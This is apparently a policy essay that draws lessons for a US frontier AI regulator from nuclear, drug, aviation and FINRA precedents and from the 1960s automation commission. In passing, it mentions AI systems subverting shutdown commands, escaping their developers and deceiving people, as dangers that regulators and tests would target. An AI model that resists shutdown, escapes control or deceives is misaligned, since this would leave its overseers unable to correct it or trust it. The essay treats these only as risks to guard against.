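The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exists because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had conflicting jobs. From 1954, the older commission had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics in the 1960s said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. According to the NRC's *Our History*, even supporters of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the law that split the commission on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

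This history is a warning for the current AI bills, several of which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business. A separate agency can still come under pressure to promote an industry. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that President Trump's 2025 orders on nuclear power had compromised the NRC's political independence, partly by making it send rule changes to the White House for approval. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects that claim.

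The older of two licensing routes requires a utility to get one permit to build a plant and another licence to run it. The utility first submits a safety analysis of the design, the site and a range of hypothetical accidents. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check the analysis against the regulations, an independent committee reviews it, and a three-member board holds a compulsory public hearing. The utility later submits the final design and emergency procedures to get its operating licence. Since 1989 a utility has also been able to apply for a combined licence, which specifies in advance the tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC can also certify a standard reactor design for 15 years, so that later applicants don't have to reargue its safety, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*.

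The nuclear construction permit resembles approval before training, and the operating licence resembles approval before release. However, inspectors can safely check a finished plant because a new reactor cannot melt down until the operator loads fuel, whereas a model can already be dangerous before training ends.

The NRC's resident inspectors are easier to copy. Until the late 1970s, inspectors travelled from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time at the plants. In 1978 the NRC began stationing inspectors on site, and every plant now has at least two. They read operators' logs, watch repairs and hear safety concerns from employees. Congress worried that no single inspector would know enough about every part of a plant, and that daily contact with staff would erode inspectors' objectivity. The NRC therefore uses residents as generalists and sends specialists to help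 them. It also discourages residents from socialising with plant staff and moves each resident after seven years at most.

A frontier AI company could have the same arrangement, with a few resident generalists and visiting experts in virology or hacking. Seven years would be far too long for a resident to stay at one company, which might release dozens of models in that time. Two years would be more sensible.

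### Why American reactors became so expensive

American reactors became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience, whereas costs in most industries fall. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the latest two reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. The initial estimate was $14 billion.

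Some evidence suggests that regulation made nuclear plants more expensive and slower to build. In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the NRC tightened its rules. Reactors that were under construction at the time and later completed had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* attributes this mainly to new requirements that applied to half-built plants and forced builders to redesign and redo their work.

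But poor management mattered too. Workers in one survey were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of problems such as missing tools and overcrowded work areas. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering services and supervision. They also attributed roughly 30% of the 1976–2017 rise in construction costs for containment buildings, the airtight shells around reactors, to direct interference from safety compliance. That figure probably understates the effect of regulation, because safety concerns also influenced redesigns that they counted separately.

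The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a study of 349 reactors in seven countries. The United States was the outlier, with the worst record on costs. In South Korea, where one utility owns and builds all the plants, costs fell steadily. This suggests that a country can license reactors without making them unaffordable. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study used data selectively and left out interest costs.

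Interest can make delay very expensive. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion before interest, and the builder spends the money at a steady rate and borrows at 8%. The total is about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and about $8 billion if it takes 11, with the same amount of concrete and labour.

It is much harder to say how much safety the country got in return. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that the data cannot show whether the stricter licensing of the 1970s made plants safer. Nobody is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial power reactor. But utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. The public rarely blames a nuclear regulator for those deaths, so the regulator has little reason to count them.

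An AI regulator should be able to avoid changing the rules during a project. A reactor can take a decade to build, so a promise not to change its requirements could leave it with outdated safety standards. A training run may take only ten weeks, so the regulator could keep its requirements unchanged during each run, with an exception for serious new dangers, and still update them several times a year.

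The NRC is trying to approve new plants within 18 months, down from several years. Under a rule it finalised in October 2026, hearings on disputed issues can begin while staff are reviewing an application. The NRC expects to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). Running the review and the hearing together would also make sense for AI, but a six-month hearing would be almost useless to a developer that plans to replace its model within a year.

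### Drug trials and the 1962 law

A drug company usually tests a new molecule on animals first, then needs the FDA's permission to test it on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients, first in small groups and then in larger ones. The company submits the results, and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug, for which uses and with what warnings. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this combination of compulsory testing and a veto "approval regulation". They note that most of the cost comes from the experiments, not from the agency's decision.

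The FDA gained these powers after disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used this limited power in 1960 and 1961 to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Seventeen of them were born in the United States, where the manufacturer had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials.

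In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review new drug applications, required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and tightened control over trials. The efficacy requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Tighter control over trials might have prevented some of the birth defects it caused in the United States. This part of the law is the most relevant to AI, because a model can also cause harm before anyone approves it for sale.

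The efficacy rule had large benefits and drawbacks. Experts re-examined drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 for the FDA and found about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs per year had fallen by more than half after the law passed. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the drugs that never reached the market would not have worked.

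An AI law mostly doesn't need to require proof that a model works. Drugs need trials because a patient who recovers can't tell whether the drug helped, whereas a programmer finds out fairly quickly whether a model writes good code. The regulator would need evidence of benefits only if the law weighed them against catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act does.

### Lives lost to delay and lives saved

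By the late 1980s, companies and patients were complaining about slow FDA drug reviews. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency committed to deadlines. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Reviews had begun to speed up before the fees took effect, so the fees don't explain all of the improvement.

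Faster drug reviews appear to have saved far more years of life than they lost. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that no more than 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

This is good evidence for giving a regulator enough staff, but weaker evidence for strict deadlines. Carpenter and two other colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The estimate of life-years also compares slow approval with faster approval, not with having no approval requirement. Nobody can count the drugs as harmful as thalidomide that companies never tried to sell because they expected the FDA to refuse them.

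*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying one AI model could do more harm than delaying one treatment, because the same model can help with many diseases. This argument is strong for most models but less convincing for a model with very dangerous abilities. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, whereas a model that helped someone start a pandemic would harm people who had never used it.

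The FDA's record after approval is also discouraging. Companies often promise further studies in return for approval, but Carpenter and Ezell report that for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. The FDA has limited leverage once sales begin because it is difficult to withdraw a drug that patients depend on. An AI licence that expired after a few months would give the developer a stronger reason to complete the studies it had promised.

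The FDA has great leverage before it approves a drug, because the company can't sell it until then. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines, which rich technology firms can treat as a routine expense. It also credits the approval requirement with producing much of what we know about how drugs work, since companies had to gather the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell add that companies behave well partly because they will soon need approval for another product. That motive should be at least as strong in AI, where developers release new models every few months. But a company that never plans to sell its model would have no reason to fear that a regulator will block its release.

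### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new type of aircraft through a process that *Certified Safe* adapts for AI. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on the requirements, and the manufacturer then shows that the design meets them through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA then issues a type certificate for the design. If the manufacturer later modifies the aircraft, it can apply for an amended certificate, and officials concentrate on what has changed.

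*Certified Safe* calls this process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, though this did not result from a design that the FAA should have rejected. More seriously, the count covers only American aviation, so it omits the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

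The FAA authorises employees of the manufacturer to make most of the checks on its behalf. The GAO has put the delegated share of certification work at more than 90%. Delegation is practical because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to replace them. But those engineers depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

The Boeing 737 MAX updated a 1960s design with larger engines that changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots could not regain control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again for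 20 months.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's submissions did not present MCAS as a complete system. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. They had reviewed parts of the change without seeing how it affected the whole aircraft.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, in September 2020, dealt more with incentives. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. One of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers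 had sometimes overruled their own experts when Boeing asked them to.

In December 2018, between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash followed three months later.

The MAX also shows that a numerical standard gives little protection when its assumptions are wrong. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and the calculation behind the MAX's certificate assumed that pilots would react in time. The MAX had made roughly 500,000 flights before regulators grounded it. If those flights averaged two hours each, its two crashes amount to one every 500,000 hours, which is 2,000 times the limit. Two events are a small sample, but bad luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

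The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations would be outside the developer, unlike Boeing's authorised employees, though the developer would still pay them. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with them. An AI law could copy both measures. It could also delegate less, since government evaluators could cover the five or so frontier labs, whereas the FAA could never do every check itself for the whole aircraft industry.

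### How a frontier model differs

| | Reactor | Drug | Airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What approval covers | One plant or a standard design | One product for stated uses | One type of aircraft | A model that others may retrain or connect to new tools |
| How regulators measure failure | Core damage, radiation released | Illness and death in trials | Crashes per flight-hour | No agreed measure for some of the gravest dangers |
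| Usual time between versions | Decades | Often never changes | Years | Months |
| Who is at risk before approval | Mostly construction workers | Trial participants | Test crews | Potentially anyone, if the model escapes or someone steals it |

The most basic difference between drugs and general AI models is that the models have no defined use. A heart drug has to help the heart without destroying the liver, and doctors have spent decades learning how to measure that damage. The same general model can draft a contract or attack a network. The AI Now Institute (2024) argued that FDA-style approval therefore suits particular applications of AI better than the underlying models, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more optimistic and draws on the FDA for principles for overseeing the most capable foundation models.

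A regulator that approved only applications would miss theft and loss of control, which are risks of the underlying model. It can instead license the model by testing for a list of specific dangers, but the list may omit the one that turns out to matter. Carpenter and Ezell point out that banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices.

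Licensing could also be too slow. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* estimates that models last only 10 to 15 months. If that is right, an 18-month review of the kind the NRC is aiming for would approve them after they were obsolete. Following the example of the NRC's certified designs, a regulator could approve a developer's security, monitoring and shutdown systems once a year, then spend a few weeks reviewing what is new in each model. The 737 MAX shows the danger of this shortcut, so the regulator should test the complete model each time and treat an unexpected jump in ability as a reason for a full review.

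Unlike a rejected drug sitting on a shelf, a rejected model can still do harm, because it remains worth stealing and its developer may still be using it. An AI regulator therefore has to control development more tightly than the FDA controls a laboratory. Reactor licensing is the closer precedent, because the NRC is involved before construction starts and its inspectors stay for as long as the plant operates.

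Having few developers is mostly an advantage. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can watch all of them. But the regulator would also have few cases to learn from, and each refusal would be a national political event. It might hesitate to block one of five developers, much as the FAA hesitated to ground an aircraft from the country's only maker of large airliners.

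The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of licensing, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and a bad fit for fast-moving AI. Yet it credits the FDA with due process, some predictability and congressional oversight, all of which it found lacking when the White House vetted models in the summer of 2026.

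## Where the body sits, who controls it and what it costs

The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the industry it regulated, and FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts. An AI regulator could fail in the same ways, and its legal form affects how likely that is. American proposals range from an official chosen by the Commerce Secretary alone to a private board with seats for AI companies.

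| Form | Example | Who chooses the leaders | Who can remove them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office in an existing department | FRONTIER Act (Commerce), Hawley–Blumenthal bill (Energy) | Department's secretary | Secretary | Mostly taxpayers |
| New cabinet-level agency | Sanders–Casar bill | President, normally with Senate approval | President | Taxpayers |
| Multi-member commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | President, with Senate approval | President | Taxpayers or licence holders |
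| Supervised private body | FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers | Its members and board | Its board | Industry |

### An office inside Commerce or Energy

An existing department can start quickly because it already has lawyers, buildings and a payroll. The FRONTIER Act would use the Commerce Department, relying on a new Under Secretary for AI Security. But the July text, published by Rep. Trahan's office, mentions that official's appointment only in its definitions, which leave the choice to the Secretary of Commerce. No section establishes an office, authorises a budget or allows salaries above the normal federal scale. The June draft of the Great American AI Act provided all three for CAISI, which the July bill never mentions.

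The deadlines make this worse. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists three sets of regulations that the Under Secretary would have to finish within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If the Secretary took 60 days to appoint someone, and that person took another 60 to hire staff, 60 days would remain to draft all three, collect public comments and publish final versions. Agencies commonly allow at least 30 days for comments alone.

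Unlike other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need Senate confirmation. Skipping confirmation would save time, but senators would lose their chance to ask about conflicts of interest. It would also limit the Under Secretary's independence, because the Constitution lets a department head appoint someone alone only if a Senate-confirmed official supervises that person's work. The Secretary of Commerce would therefore make the final decision on the rules and on emergency orders.

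In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced another bill, by Jay Obernolte, that has some of the missing provisions and would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's text gives Commerce 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" under a different official, the Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the department's testers and its regulator would have different bosses and would compete for the same few experts.

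The regulator in Trahan's November revision could block dangerous models, so it would need a budget and hiring authority even more than the one in the July version did. Congress should also start the 180-day period when the office opens rather than when the bill becomes law.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would place the programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have classified computers and staff with security clearances. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights, according to LegisLetter. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with proposals for a future agency and options for extreme cases, up to nationalisation.

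This is a reasonable way to gather evidence before choosing a permanent regulator, but making the department the permanent regulator would be riskier. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, objects that the department lacks a regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. It also descends from the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that promoted nuclear power. Since November 2025 it has run the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, so it would be regulating companies whose products it wants to use.

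### A separate agency and the president's power to fire

According to the summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the cabinet-level agency in the Sanders–Casar bill would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The agency's head could argue with the Commerce Secretary as an equal. A board of AI experts would give independent advice but could not overrule the agency's head or the president.

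The United States usually limits a president's control over an agency by putting a commission in charge. Typically, five members serve staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. None of the main AI bills proposes a commission, and commissions are less protected from the president than they used to be. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. A 1935 Supreme Court precedent had let Congress forbid such dismissals, but when Slaughter sued, the Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

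According to Thomas, the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another, so Congress should choose by expertise. That goes slightly too far, because a president who wants a particular licence refused has to persuade or replace three commissioners instead of one official, and a dissenting commissioner can tell outsiders what happened in a published opinion.

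But a president can also leave seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had fired a member, leaving it without a quorum (the minimum number of members needed to act). If an AI commission lost its quorum, it could not approve new models. Congress could let senior staff handle routine licences during a vacancy, with a right of appeal once the commission had enough members again.

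Published reasons and a right of appeal would still help, no matter who can fire the regulator. A law could also require the regulator to log every contact with the White House about a particular model. A president could still dismiss a regulator for approving a rival's product, but doing so quietly would be much harder.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that brokerage firms must generally join before they can deal with the American public. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes rules for these firms, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, and it charges its members fees to pay for this work.

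FINRA's rules bind its members because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA's staff draft new rules, its board approves them, and the SEC publishes them for comment and decides whether they take effect. The SEC can also rewrite existing rules. If FINRA's examiners find a violation, the firm can settle or ask for a hearing. It can appeal the hearing decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

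In 1975, after failures of self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC more power over the rules and disciplinary decisions of the stock exchanges and FINRA's predecessor, according to the Cato Institute. An AI body might follow the same path and become, in practice, a branch of its supervisor.

The courts limit how much power Congress can give a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court found in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA, a private regulator, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the Cato Institute (2026), loose supervision lets a private body use public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. For AI, this probably means a private body could test models and negotiate repairs, but a government official should sign any order to withdraw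 a model.

### Hassabis's proposal and the Bessent plan

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in Lawfare in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. The idea became prominent in July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay supporting it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). Hassabis published his proposal under his own name, while the Bessent plan is known only from unnamed sources.

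| | Hassabis | Plan attributed to Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Federal government, no agency named | SEC |
| Who sets the standards | Standards body with a mostly independent board | AI and financial companies would have a larger role |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Tests | Hacking, biological threats, deception and other risks | Unclear |
| Compulsory? | Voluntary at first, then required for sale in the US | Reportedly closer to the existing voluntary review |

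In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that companies share models up to 30 days before release. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and keep some of them secret from developers. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. The rules could also cover foreign and open models. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

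Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The difference matters most in the early years, because under Hassabis's plan a developer could ignore the body until its tests had been shown to work. Hassabis does not specify who would decide that they had.

Besides the SEC, other federal agencies supervise self-regulatory bodies for the electricity grid, futures trading and horse racing. Fortune (2026) was therefore not quite right to explain the choice of the SEC by calling it the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. The SEC's authority over stockbrokers does not extend to AI models, and Congress would have to pass a new law whichever agency it chose. The SEC also has little expertise in pathogens or hacking.

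The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body covering the most advanced models, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on it had stalled. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, gave the same account on 28 August. The draft closely resembles the Bessent plan, though neither report clearly establishes that they are the same. On 25 September, Trump said that Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become his "AI czar", and announced plans for an AI force, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force followed in October. It is a committee of officials led by Jay Clayton, a former SEC chair, and has no industry board.

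An executive order alone could not have made such a body's rules binding. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust law, and then have the government buy AI only from companies that followed the resulting standards. That would pressure companies that want government contracts, but others could stay out of the agreement.

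### Preventing capture by the industry

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the industry governors vote together, they can tie a vote with the support of one public governor and win it with two. An AI body would need a larger public majority, because a handful of companies with similar interests could agree on a position much more easily than thousands of brokerage firms.

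Thomas would let only the board remove its members, so a president couldn't fire them. New independent governors would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. Thomas sees this as a way to find people whom both groups respect, but it would also give companies a veto over anyone they expect to be strict. A president would still have some influence, because the supervising agency would approve the body's budget and could reject new governors.

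*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by three former officials and policy researchers, compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies in 2008, whose fees came from the companies they rated. It argues that only money from neutral sources should fund decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean, but would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem that brokers' records never posed for FINRA.

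Public regulators can also come to depend on fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, got 12 to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual, a savings bank it supervised leniently until the bank failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency. If five AI developers shared a regulator's costs equally, each would supply 20%, a larger share than Washington Mutual did.

Thomas instead proposes charging the companies that sell computing power, so that the cost spreads to all their customers. If they sold $200 billion of computing in a year, a charge of 0.1% would raise $200 million. This is a good idea, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing and also build or invest in frontier models, so Congress should fix the rate in law to prevent them from bargaining over it.

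The main argument for a private body is that it can pay higher salaries. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let a government regulator hire outside the federal pay scale and fund itself through industry fees, but argues that it has never given one regulator both advantages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury, comes close. It sets its own salaries, is funded by compulsory charges on the banks it supervises, and keeps examiners inside the largest ones. It does not pay anyone $1 million a year, and it must follow ordinary rulemaking procedures. But it has no industry governors, which makes it a better model for licensing than FINRA. Engineers from AI companies could still help write the tests.

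### Money, staff and pay

CAISI had $10 million a year in mid-2025, according to FAS, and its current appropriation is about $15 million. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, but Congress decides each year how much to appropriate and often provides less than it has authorised.

The FAS memo estimates that an enlarged CAISI, with 80 to 150 technical staff, would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million, partly for computers secure enough to hold model weights. The $100 million would therefore cover a mid-sized institute's running costs but not the cost of setting it up. A licensing authority would also need inspectors, lawyers and people to hear appeals. For comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends about $950 million a year.

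FAS puts CAISI's 2025 budget at about a tenth of the British institute's. That comparison seems to be based on Britain's initial £100 million for its institute, which was not an annual budget. By 2025 the British institute was spending about £66 million a year, still almost six times CAISI's current appropriation.

Most American civil servants can earn at most just under $200,000, and the special pay scales that FAS suggests for senior scientists stop at around $230,000. Thomas uses $1 million as the benchmark for a good AI engineer. At that rate, CAISI could hire 15 people with its whole appropriation and would have nothing left for computers. Paying the earlier estimate's 100 evaluators inside companies at the same rate would use up a $100 million budget.

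A regulator probably doesn't need to match the companies' pay. The British institute has recruited researchers from leading labs for much less, because some people want to do this work and government testers see models from several companies. But CAISI lost two senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, in 2026. A sensible budget would include very high salaries for a few specialists in fields such as virology and model training, and ordinary professional salaries for the inspectors who check records and security.

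Staff who move between the regulator and AI companies can also have conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab next year may avoid offending it, and one who has just left a lab may own shares worth more than a decade of government pay. A long ban on joining AI companies after leaving the regulator would reduce the first problem but deter many of the best applicants, since nearly all the other jobs in their field are at those companies. Requiring evaluators to take six months of paid leave before joining a company they had assessed would be fairer, and would cost $3 million a year if 20 people earning $300,000 left each year. New staff should have to sell their AI shares before they work on any licence.

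### Temporary study commissions

When Congress can't agree on a regulator, it can ask a commission to study the question. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the 2018 defence authorisation law. Senior members of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the Defense Secretary chose two and the Commerce Secretary one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and other members came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. These members knew the technology well, but their companies stood to gain from the government spending the commission recommended. The commission opened its meetings and records to the public only after a privacy group sued.

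The commission's final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long. Congress acted on several of its proposals, mostly those that matched what legislators already wanted. The 2021 defence law moved the Pentagon's AI centre closer to the department's leadership, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 funded American chip factories, as the commission had urged. Congress did not provide the $32 billion a year that the commission wanted for non-military AI research by 2026, or create the proposed academy to train digital specialists for government.

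The National AI Commission Act, which Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced in June 2023, dealt more directly with regulation. It would have created a commission of 20 members from computer science, civil society, industry, labour and government, with Democrats and Republicans each appointing 10. The commission would have reviewed how federal agencies oversee AI and recommended any new structures they needed. It would have had six months to write an interim report, another six for a final one and a further year for a follow-up. It would have had no power to license or stop anything, and the bill lapsed.

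If Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2023 and the commission had kept to that schedule, the follow-up would have appeared around the start of 2026, a few months before Mythos. Officials might then have had an agreed plan to use in June instead of an old export law. As of December 2026, however, Congress has detailed bills to choose from, and another year of study would mostly delay the choice. A temporary commission would be more useful for studying AI's effects on employment, where experts still disagree about what is happening and far fewer detailed bills exist. Congress set up a temporary commission to study automation's effects on employment in 1964.

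## Planning for job losses and social disruption

By the mid-1960s, computers had begun to run assembly lines and do secretarial work. *Confronting Automation*, by the historian McGee, describes the resulting "automation panic" among the American press and public. In August 1964, unemployment was about 5%, and many people blamed the machines. Congress responded that month by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which is the closest precedent for a public body that plans for AI's effects on employment.

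### The automation commission of 1964–66

Congress asked the commission to assess the pace of technological change, predict which industries, occupations and places it would affect over the next ten years, and recommend how governments should share the costs. It also asked about effects on communities, families and "human values". The 14 members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The New York Review of Books pointed out that only two members were economists.

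The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that machines had not caused the general rise in unemployment. Output per hour of work had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% a year before then, but the commission thought the economy could absorb this increase if total demand grew fast enough. Between 1953 and 1960 demand had grown too slowly, and an extra 0.4% of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. The commission believed that technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but that the number of people out of work and how long they stayed unemployed depended on demand.

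The commission's main recommendations were still ambitious. It wanted the government to become the employer of last resort, starting with 500,000 public service jobs for about $2 billion, or $4,000 a job (roughly $40,000 in today's money). It also wanted Congress to guarantee families a minimum income and to study a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set level. Because existing welfare rules cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar a family earned, the commission wanted payments to shrink more gradually.

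By the time the report appeared, unemployment had fallen to about 4%, and much of the urgency had gone. Congress never guaranteed anyone a job or an income. The House passed President Nixon's version of an income floor in 1970, but the Senate did not. Congress did enact two of the commission's ideas. In 1970 it created a permanent programme of extended unemployment benefits, and later in the decade it paid for more than 700,000 public service jobs before ending that programme in the early 1980s. Many other people had campaigned for these measures, so it is hard to say how much credit the commission deserves.

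The commission could look ten years ahead with some confidence because technology spread slowly. Its studies suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach commercial use and another five to have a large economic effect, so almost everything that would matter by 1976 was already visible. An AI commission can't count on such slow change. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A one-off report would soon be out of date, so the planning body should be permanent.

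### Collecting the data

Planners first need to know what employers are doing, but each source of data is incomplete. Payroll records show hiring and pay every month, but they usually come from a private company whose clients may not be typical. Household surveys include people without jobs, but their samples become very small when researchers look at one age group in one occupation. Job advertisements show what employers intend, which may differ from what they do.

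Data on unemployment insurance claims are available quickly and cover most layoffs. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), a dashboard developed with the state's employment department, uses them to follow AI-related job losses. But graduates who have never had a job generally can't claim, so the data would miss a fall in entry-level hiring.

Researchers also have to decide which jobs count as "exposed" to AI. Exposure normally means that AI could do many of an occupation's tasks, whether or not any employer uses it that way. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which could make studies easier to compare if researchers adopt them. Exposure is a poor guide to when AI will affect employment. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that firms may cut hiring because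 they expect AI to do the work, before they have deployed it.

### What the evidence shows so far

AI has not caused a wave of layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. Most of the evidence of harm concerns job seekers.

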